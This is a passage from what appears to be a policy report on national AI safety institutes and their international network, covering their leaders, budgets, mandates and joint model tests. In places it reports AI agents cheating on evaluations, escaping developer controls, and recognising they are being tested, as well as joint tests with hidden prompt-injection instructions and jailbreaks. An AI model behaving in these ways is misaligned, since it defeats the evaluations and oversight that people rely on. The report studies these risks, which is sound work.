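CAISI was also told to compare American models with those of rival countries and to look for backdoors "and other covert, malicious behavior" in the foreign ones. Finding hidden behaviour in a model is close to what alignment researchers do when they look for deception. But the instruction applies only to adversaries' systems and covers deception their developers might have planted. Someone with Christiano's skills could work on this problem without studying whether an American model had developed aims of its own.

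The results are visible in the centre's published work. Every model named in NIST's list of the centre's output since 2025 isChinese: two generations of DeepSeek's models, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Much of the centre's other work is about measurement, including a paper on the statistics of model evaluations and another on monitoring deployed AI systems.

### Who has led the centre

| Head | Earlier work | Time in post | Reason for leaving |
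|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic policy | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of president |
| Collin Burns | Research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Four days in April 2026 | Disputed |
| Chris Fall | Energy Department, then the research non-profit MITRE | April to July 2026 | Resigned; an official called the post temporary |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Engineering dean at Purdue University | Since July 2026 | Still acting in November 2026 |

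It is less clear who was in charge during the 14 months between Kelly and Burns. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the Trump administration had lost in about a year, but did not name the first.

The clearest dispute over anyone's background concerns Burns's removal. Mitchell reports the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department decided "to move in a different direction" and chose Fall. Her story originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post had reported that officials asked him to resign.

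Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The objection to Burns therefore seems to have been about his former employer's quarrel with the government rather than effective altruism or his view of AI risk. Lutnick's department had been willing to put a researcher from the leading AI companies in charge before the White House intervened, which suggests that even an administration hostile to "safety" found it hard to find experienced testers elsewhere.

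Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, MeriTalk reported. He resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In April, however, the department had announced him as the "next Director," and the statement it gave Mitchell mentioned no time limit. CyberScoop got no further details about why he left.

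Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November. None of these later heads, whatever their background, stayed long enough to build a research programme.

### The limits on publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

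A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those officials. In that account, the officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues reportedly complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

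Politicians from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked Lutnick why the centre had reportedly stopped releasing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, since Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study both.

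During the pause, CAISI could evidently still publish some work on the security of Chinese models, which suited the administration's aims. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST's list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

The centre was renamed CAISSI after Trump's September order on the term "artificial intelligence". He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The centre's instructions changed little with the new name.

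A change in who supervised the staff could matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, around the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

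In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

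Transformer reported that CAISI tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to it, but that the results seemed to have little influence on the decision and that the president's advisers and business leaders mattered more.

### Agents that cheat or escape

The centre has nonetheless begun to study AI that does things nobody asked for. Its research blog has an article called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task the test was meant to measure, for example by finding the answer online. This matters to a standards agency because a test that agents can cheat on gives the wrong measurement. Alignment researchers study the same behaviour as a sign that a system is pursuing something other than what its designers intended.

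NIST also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems. The AI Action Plan prompted the work.

In October CAISSI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, which came closer to addressing loss of control than any of CAISSI's earlier public guidance. According to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), they cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The practices apply to the training and testing of models, so they are aimed at the companies that build them. The NSA took part through its own AI security centre (NSA, 2026).

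By then AI agents had escaped their developers' controls in several real cases, which made loss of control a demonstrable risk. Christiano may have helped to write the practices, but a cybersecurity official would not have needed to know any alignment theory to see the use of a plan for an agent that breaks into other people's computers. The timing fits a response to events better than the arrival of a specialist two and a half years earlier.

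The centre still works on misuse, and the White House's action in June did not stop its guidance on methods. In November the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives people with a task compared with their other resources (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

### Why Christiano left less of a mark

CAISI's small budget partly explains what it studied. According to Transformer, the centre had about $15 million in 2026, from its $10 million budget and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Transformer put this at about a sixth of UK AISI's budget, while the Associated Press put it at an eighth because it counted only the $10 million. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on the centre, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the AI Action Plan.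 UK AISI's Alignment Project alone was worth more than twice CAISI's annual funding, so Christiano could not have copied it. But a small budget does not explain why the centre published no short papers on alignment or safety cases, which would have cost very little.

The directors left, but Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, more than two years after his appointment, so short tenure explains less than it might seem to. He had a supportive government for only about nine months, until Trump took office, whereas Irving had been at UK AISI for 13 months when its alignment agenda came out. If Labour had forbidden such work in January 2025, Irving would have left behind little more than a plan for safety cases and a few early results. The timing of elections may therefore explain some of the contrast between the two recruits.

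Trump's officials can explain the centre's narrow instructions since 2025 and its silence about some of its tests. But Christiano's job description, AI 800-1 and the plans for TRAINS already focused on misuse in 2024, and all three came from Biden's appointees. Those appointees had chosen Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, and given him national security tests to run. They may have wanted his skill at testing models more than his ideas about what to test for.

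NIST's culture probably also mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the instructions. Christiano joined an agency that had done measurement work for more than a century and had its own specialists in AI risk, while UK AISI's predecessor had to build its team almost from nothing. The reported threats to resign, if they happened, would have given him reason to stay close to measurement. Even if they did not, Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had promised guidelines with empirical support. Proofs about hypothetical debates between future systems would have been difficult to propose there.

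The comparison suggests that hiring someone from the safety community is not enough by itself to redirect an institute. Irving's background mattered in London because his superiors had left much of his job undecided and had money to spend on what he chose. If Raimondo had appointed a biosecurity specialist instead of Christiano, the American institute would very probably still have written guidance on misuse, tested models with the British and set up a taskforce with the security agencies. Christiano's choices may have affected which abilities the centre tested for and how hard it tried to find them, but this is harder to judge because much of that work has never been public.

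## Institutes staffed from standards bodies, universities and ministries

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 under a former IBM researcher who was working for an insurance company. Many of her staff were on loan from ministries and businesses. Singapore gave the role to a university centre that worked on privacy and digital trust, and South Korea, France, Canada and India also used existing institutions. None of the six has a leader who clearly comes from the safety community. If staffing shapes agendas, these institutes should do less work on loss of control than UK AISI and more on bias. Broadly they do, but they have also had less money, different instructions and much less access to unreleased models, which could also explain the difference.

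In the table, "unclear" means that the institute's public aims neither clearly include the subject nor rule it out.

| Country | Host and known funding | Leadership | Published work or projects | Loss of control | Misuse | Bias | Language and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency; ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion, in supplementary budgets | Akiko Murakami, from IBM and the insurer Sompo | Guides to evaluation and red teaming; free testing software | No | Tests planned | Yes | Yes |
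| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University; S$50 million grant to the centre | Lam Kwok Yan, professor of computing | Tests in several languages; study of data leaks by AI agents | Through the Singapore Consensus | Through the Singapore Consensus | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | Kim Myuhng-joo, professor of information security | Study of data leaks by AI agents, with Singapore | Named at launch | Named at launch | Unclear | Joint tests |
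| France | INESIA, which links the cyber agency ANSSI with public laboratories | Steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Joint tests with other institutes | Unclear | Yes, as a security risk | Unclear | Joint tests |
| Canada | The innovation department, with the National Research Council and CIFAR; C$50 million | Research programme first led by a law professor and a specialist in machine-learning security | Research grants; joint tests | Yes, through grants | Unclear | Unclear | Joint tests |
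| India | The electronics and IT ministry, with a network of universities | Run as a network, without one central laboratory | Projects on reducing bias, protecting privacy and detecting deepfakes | Unclear | Deepfakes | Yes | Yes |

### Japan's guides

Murakami spent 22 years at IBM Japan before joining Sompo, where she is still group chief data officer. The Japanese institute lists two deputies (J-AISI, 2025). One came from the IT company NTT Data and later worked on the government's data strategy, and the other is a career official who had worked on telecommunications and cybersecurity. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies take part in the institute's work.

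J-AISI defines AI safety broadly. Its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency under the term, and lists psychological and economic harm among the risks. A year earlier, Kyle had told the British institute not to work on bias.

Murakami's background may have made this definition a natural choice, but the economy and communications ministries had already settled much of it in their April 2024 guidelines for businesses that use AI. The institute put those guidelines at the centre of its own work, and its first evaluation guide came out five months after the guidelines. The institute's mandate therefore explains the breadth of the Japanese agenda at least as well as its staffing does.

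Most of J-AISI's publications help companies check their own systems. Its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024) sets out what developers and providers should consider when evaluating an AI system, and a new version in July 2026 added AI agents. A companion guide explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute has also published a handbook on data quality, advice for companies that appoint a chief AI officer, and a plan for responding to AI incidents. More than 30 organisations have joined its working groups on robots, healthcare, data quality and certification.

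In September 2025 the institute released free software and test questions so that companies could apply the guides. This went beyond its original plan to do no research and development of its own, although contractors, including the electronics company NEC, did much of the building.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a plan for strengthening the country's AI safety institute, says the institute had produced only guides and could not properly test models itself because it lacked people and money. The institute had 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies, and its supplementary budget for 2024 was ¥380 million, or about £1.9 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used. The economy ministry (METI) gives the same diagnosis in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

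A lack of money is a good explanation for the absence of tests like RepliBench, which needed skilled engineers and a lot of preparation. It explains the guides' choice of subjects less well, since a guide to supervising an AI agent that resists correction would not have cost much more to write than one on data quality. Staff who had spent their careers on business data and standards probably found data quality easier to write about, and it was more useful to the companies they were writing for.

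### Japan's plan to test models

In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ordered an expansion to 200 staff, which she described as the British level. The government provided ¥8.8 billion, about £44 million at the same exchange rate, for work that included testing Japanese-language output, research on robots that work alongside people, and preparing to test advanced models before release.

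The Cabinet Office's timetable is slower than the prime minister's order suggests. The office aims for 60 people within a year and 100 within three years. In February 2026 it started asking ministries to lend staff for 13 posts. Five were for work on safety guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, three were for AI security, and none was for alignment research.

The planned tests cover chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute is also supposed to help with investigations under Japan's AI law, including cases where biased systems cause discrimination in schools or hiring. So officials chose to cover both misuse and social harms before most of the staff who would do the work had arrived.

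The plan's list of tests does not include loss of control. Alignment comes up most directly in a brief note about writing guidelines that AI systems could read, which refers to "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. The Cabinet Office also wants the institute to collect information about AI malfunctions in important systems such as the power grid. That could eventually include AI that escapes human control, but the plan presents this work as a way to keep infrastructure reliable.

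If the Japanese institute reaches 200 people and still recruits mainly from ministries, companies and national laboratories, it will resemble the hypothetical institute in this report's central question more closely than any existing body does. Its choice of tests would then be much better evidence of whether staff backgrounds shape what an institute studies than its guides have been. It has already agreed with Anthropic to share information about model evaluation and develop tests together, so it may also gain some of the access that made UK AISI unusual.

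### Stereotypes in nine countries

Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre, whose first areas of interest for AI safety were testing, safe design, content assurance and governance. The institute gets its funding through the centre's S$50 million grant, which dates from 2022, two years before the government made the centre its safety institute. Its director, Lam Kwok Yan, had led research on privacy-protecting technology and had been a part-time consultant to INTERPOL, according to SCAI's conference biography *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025).

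Singapore did test general-purpose models for bias. In November and December 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's technology industry, ran a test with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's organisation. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four language models' answers in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

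Nine months earlier, the British institute had announced that Chowdhury would no longer be one of its research directors. Her organisation, Humane Intelligence, then helped Singapore's government do the kind of work that British ministers had asked for in 2023. This makes it more plausible that UK AISI would have published bias tests if she had stayed. But Singapore's officials presumably chose Humane Intelligence because they already wanted the subject covered, so its involvement doesn't show that she changed their agenda.

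The participants' nationalities affected the result. IMDA officials said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that race may be the more prominent source of stereotypes in Singapore, while elsewhere it may be religion or a person's home region. A test that an English-speaking team wrote around American racial categories would miss some of these stereotypes. Governments in multilingual countries therefore have a reason to do this work whatever their researchers' backgrounds.

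The next test covered data leaks instead of bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data. The applications protected data less well in regional languages than in English. Officials said they had moved from testing models to testing applications because citizens mostly encounter AI through applications. The Singaporean and Korean institutes also tested whether AI agents could complete routine work without leaking sensitive information.

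Work in Singapore also shifted from stereotypes to security and privacy, even though no recruits from the safety community were in charge and no minister had announced that bias was out of scope. Officials had a different problem to work on because of new products. A British institute with more specialists in discrimination could have made a similar shift, although those specialists would have had more reason to keep working on bias.

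### Where loss of control came in

Singapore also organised one of the fullest international statements on loss of control. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes.

The Singapore Consensus has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control. It proposes measuring what a system can do to undermine human control, such as evading oversight or copying itself, and how often it tries. The contributors concluded that current systems were not yet capable enough to cause a full loss of control. They also asked for tests that remain useful when a model recognises that it is being tested, and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The document sets priorities in seven policy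 areas, including loss of control. None of the seven is specifically about bias, though one covers mental health and consumer protection.

The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who has long warned about loss of control; and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. IMDA officials coordinated the writing jointly with the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. So the subject entered Singapore's public work along with people from the safety community, much as one would expect from the staffing explanation, but these people were guests and co-authors, not the institute's staff.

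They did not necessarily impose it, since the government invited them and could have organised a conference on something else. By 2026 companies were also using far more autonomous agents than when the institute opened, so even an official with no interest in alignment theory would have had good reason to ask how people could stop one. FutureCIO (2026) reported that IMDA later expanded its work with FAR AI, a safety research group that opened an office in Singapore in August 2026. IMDA's stated purpose was to understand the abilities and risks of the most advanced systems well enough to make policy.

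Canada is another exception. Its institute relies on established research bodies, yet it helped launch the British-led Alignment Project and pays for some of the research. Canada had a particularly good supply of suitable researchers because Bengio had built one of the world's largest deep learning centres in Montreal. The British institute had also designed the project before Canada joined. A partner's staff can therefore influence what an institute pays for, and a count of the institute's own recruits would not show that influence.

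When South Korea's science ministry launched its institute in November 2024, it named loss of control, misuse and the technical limitations of AI as risks for the institute to address. Kim, the director, is an information security professor, and the host is a state laboratory with no obvious ties to the safety community. The aim of addressing loss of control may have come from the Bletchley Declaration or from the summit Korea hosted that May. The institute didn't need alignment specialists in charge to accept loss of control as part of its job. It is harder to say whether it would do much work on the subject without them, because its best-known test so far, conducted with Singapore, was about data leaks.

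### Europe's code of practice

The EU AI Office fits neither group well. It is part of the European Commission and started with €46.5 million in set-up funding, according to Araujo and colleagues. J-AISI puts the Office's staff at about 60. The Office gets its powers from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and many of its duties don't involve advanced models.

The office's most relevant publication is the code of practice for general-purpose models, which appeared in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must prove in a more burdensome way that they comply with the Act. For the most powerful models, the Act requires companies to run up-to-date evaluations, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Companies that follow the code must examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful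 manipulation and loss of control.

Outside experts drafted these rules. Matthias Samwald, who works on medical AI in Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been Michelle Donelan's adviser when the British institute began. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies manage risk, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair. The safety community was well represented but did not hold every important position.

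The experts had a legal basis for including loss of control. The Act's preamble, which legislators had approved before the drafting began, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's wording on the subject and adds the risk that models copy themselves. If a group of consumer lawyers had done the drafting, they too would have had to explain leaving out loss of control.

But the same passage also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, which did not make the final list of four. The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination as a main risk, but later drafts moved it to a longer list of possible risks for companies to consider. The law therefore explains why loss of control was eligible for the main list, but not why it stayed there when discrimination was moved.

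The drafters' interests could plausibly explain the difference, and so could the structure of the law, since other parts of the Act already dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems in areas such as hiring. AI companies were also pressing for a shorter code. My guess is that almost any drafters would have included loss of control somewhere in the code, and that its place among the four compulsory risks depended more on who the drafters were.

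### After the first wave

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan as a first wave. They left out the EU AI Office, which had arisen at the same time, as a different kind of body. Singapore and Canada looked as if they might resemble the first wave, while France's interest in innovation might mark the start of a second.

Some of this has since proved correct. France set up INESIA in February 2025 to work on national security, regulation and the reliability of models. India's institute, announced around the same time, drew on universities and emphasised the country's languages and social conditions. Araujo and colleagues had expected health, education and agriculture to matter more in India than the British model did.

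Japan now looks less like its first-wave partners. Its Cabinet Office divides the world's institutes in another way: Britain and the United States have their own technical testers, the EU and France rely on rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source tools and research communities. Japan hopes to combine all three approaches. The classification predicts the institutes' output fairly well, because a body without its own testers tends to publish guidance or pay others to do research. It has little to do with the members' views of AI risk.

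Araujo and colleagues had also warned that more institutes doing the same general tests would produce diminishing returns. A small institute could reasonably leave replication tests to the UK institute and study Japanese conversations or Singaporean stereotypes instead. This division of labour between countries would produce much the same contrast as differences in staff backgrounds.

### Comparing like with like

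Comparing all the institutes seems to support the staffing explanation, but with only six or seven of them, it is impossible to control for the other differences between them. UK AISI recruited from the safety community and built an alignment programme, while Japan and Singapore recruited elsewhere and worked more on fairness, privacy and language. But those two also had fewer people, served governments with different concerns, and lacked Britain's access to models before release. The gap in resources alone is reason for caution. The Cabinet Office put UK AISI's staff at about 200 in September 2025, more than six times Japan's total.

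Most of the contrast disappears if the comparison includes only bodies that test the most advanced models themselves. In practice, these are the British and American institutes. The EU AI Office partly qualifies because it has legal powers over the companies that make the models. Neither the British nor the American institute has published regular tests for racial or gender bias, and both have concentrated heavily on misuse. Their access to new models, and their governments' reasons for wanting that access, could explain both patterns regardless of whom the institutes recruited.

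Britain and the United States still differ in their alignment research. A simple count of recruits from the safety community can't explain that difference, since the American centre hired Christiano. The EU has mainly written rules for companies.

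## What the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to work on

Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have run a network through which their institutes choose joint projects. The members range from a British institute with its own alignment team to a Singaporean university centre that started out in data privacy. They could all accept work on AI-generated content, misuse and, increasingly, testing methods. Neither loss of control nor discrimination became a joint priority, although several members worked on one or the other at home.

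### From Seoul to San Francisco

Leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to build the network at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they agreed to make their tests compatible, share information about models where appropriate, and monitor harms and incidents. They did not name any specific risk. Every government that later joined the network had agreed to language about loss of control six months earlier, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

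The network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but that September the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final initial member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

The network met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with US AISI as its chair. It had three topics:

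- **Synthetic content**, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI. Australia and Canada later led the writing of a research agenda on it, according to the Australian Department of Industry.
- **Testing of foundation models.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot.
- **Risk assessment.** The EU AI Office coordinated a joint statement with Britain, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

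The official texts do not explain why synthetic content came first. The topic was convenient for the chair, because US AISI released its own finished guidance on it at the meeting and NIST had already made content tracing one of the four topics for its Generative AI Profile. It was also easy for the other members to accept, because a government can oppose AI-generated images of child abuse without taking a position on whether AI might escape human control.

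The subject also came with money. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* put the total at more than $11 million and itemised it:

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year |
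| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The items add up to about $11.3 million counting one year of the Korean money, or $16.7 million counting all four years. The American share was for "safe and responsible AI" in countries that received US aid, and only part of it was for research on synthetic content. Britain, which had the best-funded institute, is not on the list. Eight months later, Britain opened the larger Alignment Project, with Canada's institute among the first backers. Members that wanted to work together on loss of control could evidently do so outside the network.

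### Two texts that everyone could sign

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six qualities of a good assessment: it should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The members asked for assessments that cover "potential and existing real-world harms", a phrase that suits people worried about future systems as well as those worried about present ones. They did not mention loss of control, bias or discrimination. Each member remained free to run assessments in its own way.

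Before the meeting, an outside paper, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), had suggested a firmer goal for members, to work towards consensus on safety frameworks. These are AI companies' plans for handling the dangers of their most advanced models. The joint statement includes a little of that approach, since it recommends deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable and linking each level of risk to a set of precautions. But it doesn't specify the levels or apply them to any particular danger.

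The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* followed in 2025 and was much more specific. It covers sexual images made without consent, fraud and impersonation, and the loss of public trust when people can't tell real content from fake. Its questions for researchers include whether small adjustments to a model remove its safeguards and how to make a watermark in a text survive translation.

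The fairness concerns in this agenda are about defects in the remedies. Detection tools are more likely to flag English essays as AI-written if the writer learned English as a second language, and schemes for labelling content could widen the gap between richer and poorer countries. An institute could study both problems without testing whether a chatbot treats Black and white job applicants alike.

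Nine of the ten members endorsed the agenda. The United States, which had chaired the meeting that chose the subject, did not. American representatives attended the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, where the other members presented the agenda. The Australian account of that meeting lists among them Mark Latonero, US AISI's head of international engagement since 2024. So the same official was still attending, under a new president, when US support ended. This fits the mandate explanation better than the staffing one, though a slow approval process in Washington could also explain the missing endorsement.

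### The joint tests

The network has published three joint tests, the last in two parts:

| | Pilot | Second test | Third test: leaks and fraud | Third test: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025, with a full report in June | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore | UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two, unnamed |
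| Languages | 14, in one of three parts | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Material | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in many languages | Privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, attempts to get round safeguards | 156 tasks for AI agents in each language | 119 hacking exercises |

None of this material tests whether a model would evade human control, and none of it tests for stereotypes or discrimination.

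The pilot was more about testing methods than about safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described it as a way to explore methods, and it used tests so easy that good models already scored nearly full marks. On the school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 per cent and the American team at 96.4. After comparing code, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and read the answers in different ways, and Singapore's figure rose to 96.2. On reading comprehension, the American score was almost 10 points above the British one, largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. Such large differences between three well-equipped institutes on easy tests gave them a good practical reason to settle their methods before trying anything harder.

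In the second test, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore AISI reported that people judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to these prompts only about half the time. A third model also marked the answers, and its marks differed from the human markers' in 19 per cent of the Japanese cases. It often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

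The work on language and culture came partly from Asia. Singapore and Japan were among the leaders, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and a Japanese research centre had written 48 of the 148 privacy prompts. But Canada's institute also contributed. It handled Cantonese and pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry could not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Markers found that models avoided blunt refusals in French and Farsi as well as in Japanese and Korean. The mission statement that all ten members adopted in San Francisco had already recognised "the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity".

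An institute close to Singapore's stereotype tests of late 2024 was leading the joint test only weeks later, but the joint test's five categories did not include stereotypes. The testers chose existing sets of prompts with a good reputation, and the Singaporean material may not have been ready in time.

### Agents that leak, steal and hack

The third test moved from chatbots to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task for the part on leaks and fraud. Some were openly malicious, such as getting hold of a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data elsewhere. In the rest, the user asked for something reasonable that could easily go wrong, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password. Kenya's institute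 wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

Agents using the larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, and those using the smaller one passed 23 per cent, well below the rates for chatbots in the second test. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not complete it. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Each score comes from a single run. The judge models' verdicts differed from those of the human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

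For the hacking exercises, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office had two models try to break into practice systems under varied conditions. Taking away a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. One model used up its allowance of text in 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder exercises, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. Running each exercise ten times instead of five barely reduced the uncertainty. The choice of exercises affected the results most.

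The joint tests' most relevant finding on loss of control was unplanned. In the English-language tests, agents showed at least seven times that they thought they were in a simulation. One invented an identity to apply for a US social security number, then added that such simulations should be used "responsibly and ethically". In its agenda, published two months earlier, the British institute had treated a model's ability to recognise a test as a possible way for it to hide what it can do. Seah and colleagues treated it mainly as a reason to build more realistic tools, which is also sensible but doesn't assume that a model might hide anything.

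The United States did not take part in the second or third test, though the hacking exercises used software from its testing centre. Donald Trump's return to office does not fully explain this, because the second test came out only three weeks later, and members must have started translating and marking thousands of answers well before then.

### A network without "safety" in its name

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Trade press coverage, such as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), pointed out that the new name omits "safety".

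Neither the official account nor the joint texts record who proposed what or who objected. Washington may have insisted on the network's change of name, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, but the official account mentions no such demand. Observers had worried about politics from the start. A week after the San Francisco meeting, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether doubts about the American institute's future could hamper the cooperation, but the article was a forecast and doesn't describe the bargaining. The new name also fit the network's existing work, since its pilot under President Biden had been about measurement.

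UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agreed on after San Diego. Most are about good scientific practice, such as stating the purpose of a test, reporting uncertainty and letting others repeat the work. One is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Members left open whether a test needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. A measurement agency can do useful work without settling that question, but an institute that worries about loss of control would struggle without a risk model, because a score for autonomous work means little until someone explains how autonomy becomes dangerous.

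The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, limited the guidance to automated tests and wrote it for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds on a NIST document, so the American agency's approach remained influential after the United States had stopped joining the tests. Three members also published their own views. Singapore wrote about testing whole products instead of models alone, the approach its regulator had turned to at home. Canada argued for openness, except about details that could help people build weapons or hack computers, and France advised evaluators to start from the decision that a test should inform. The next guidance will focus on agents, which could bring the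 network closer to studying loss of control.

### The International AI Safety Report

Many governments also had a say in the International AI Safety Report, but it came out very differently. The report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, covers loss of control, bias, privacy and the effects of AI on jobs. The UK government has provided its secretariat, which sits within UK AISI. More than 100 experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the 2026 edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

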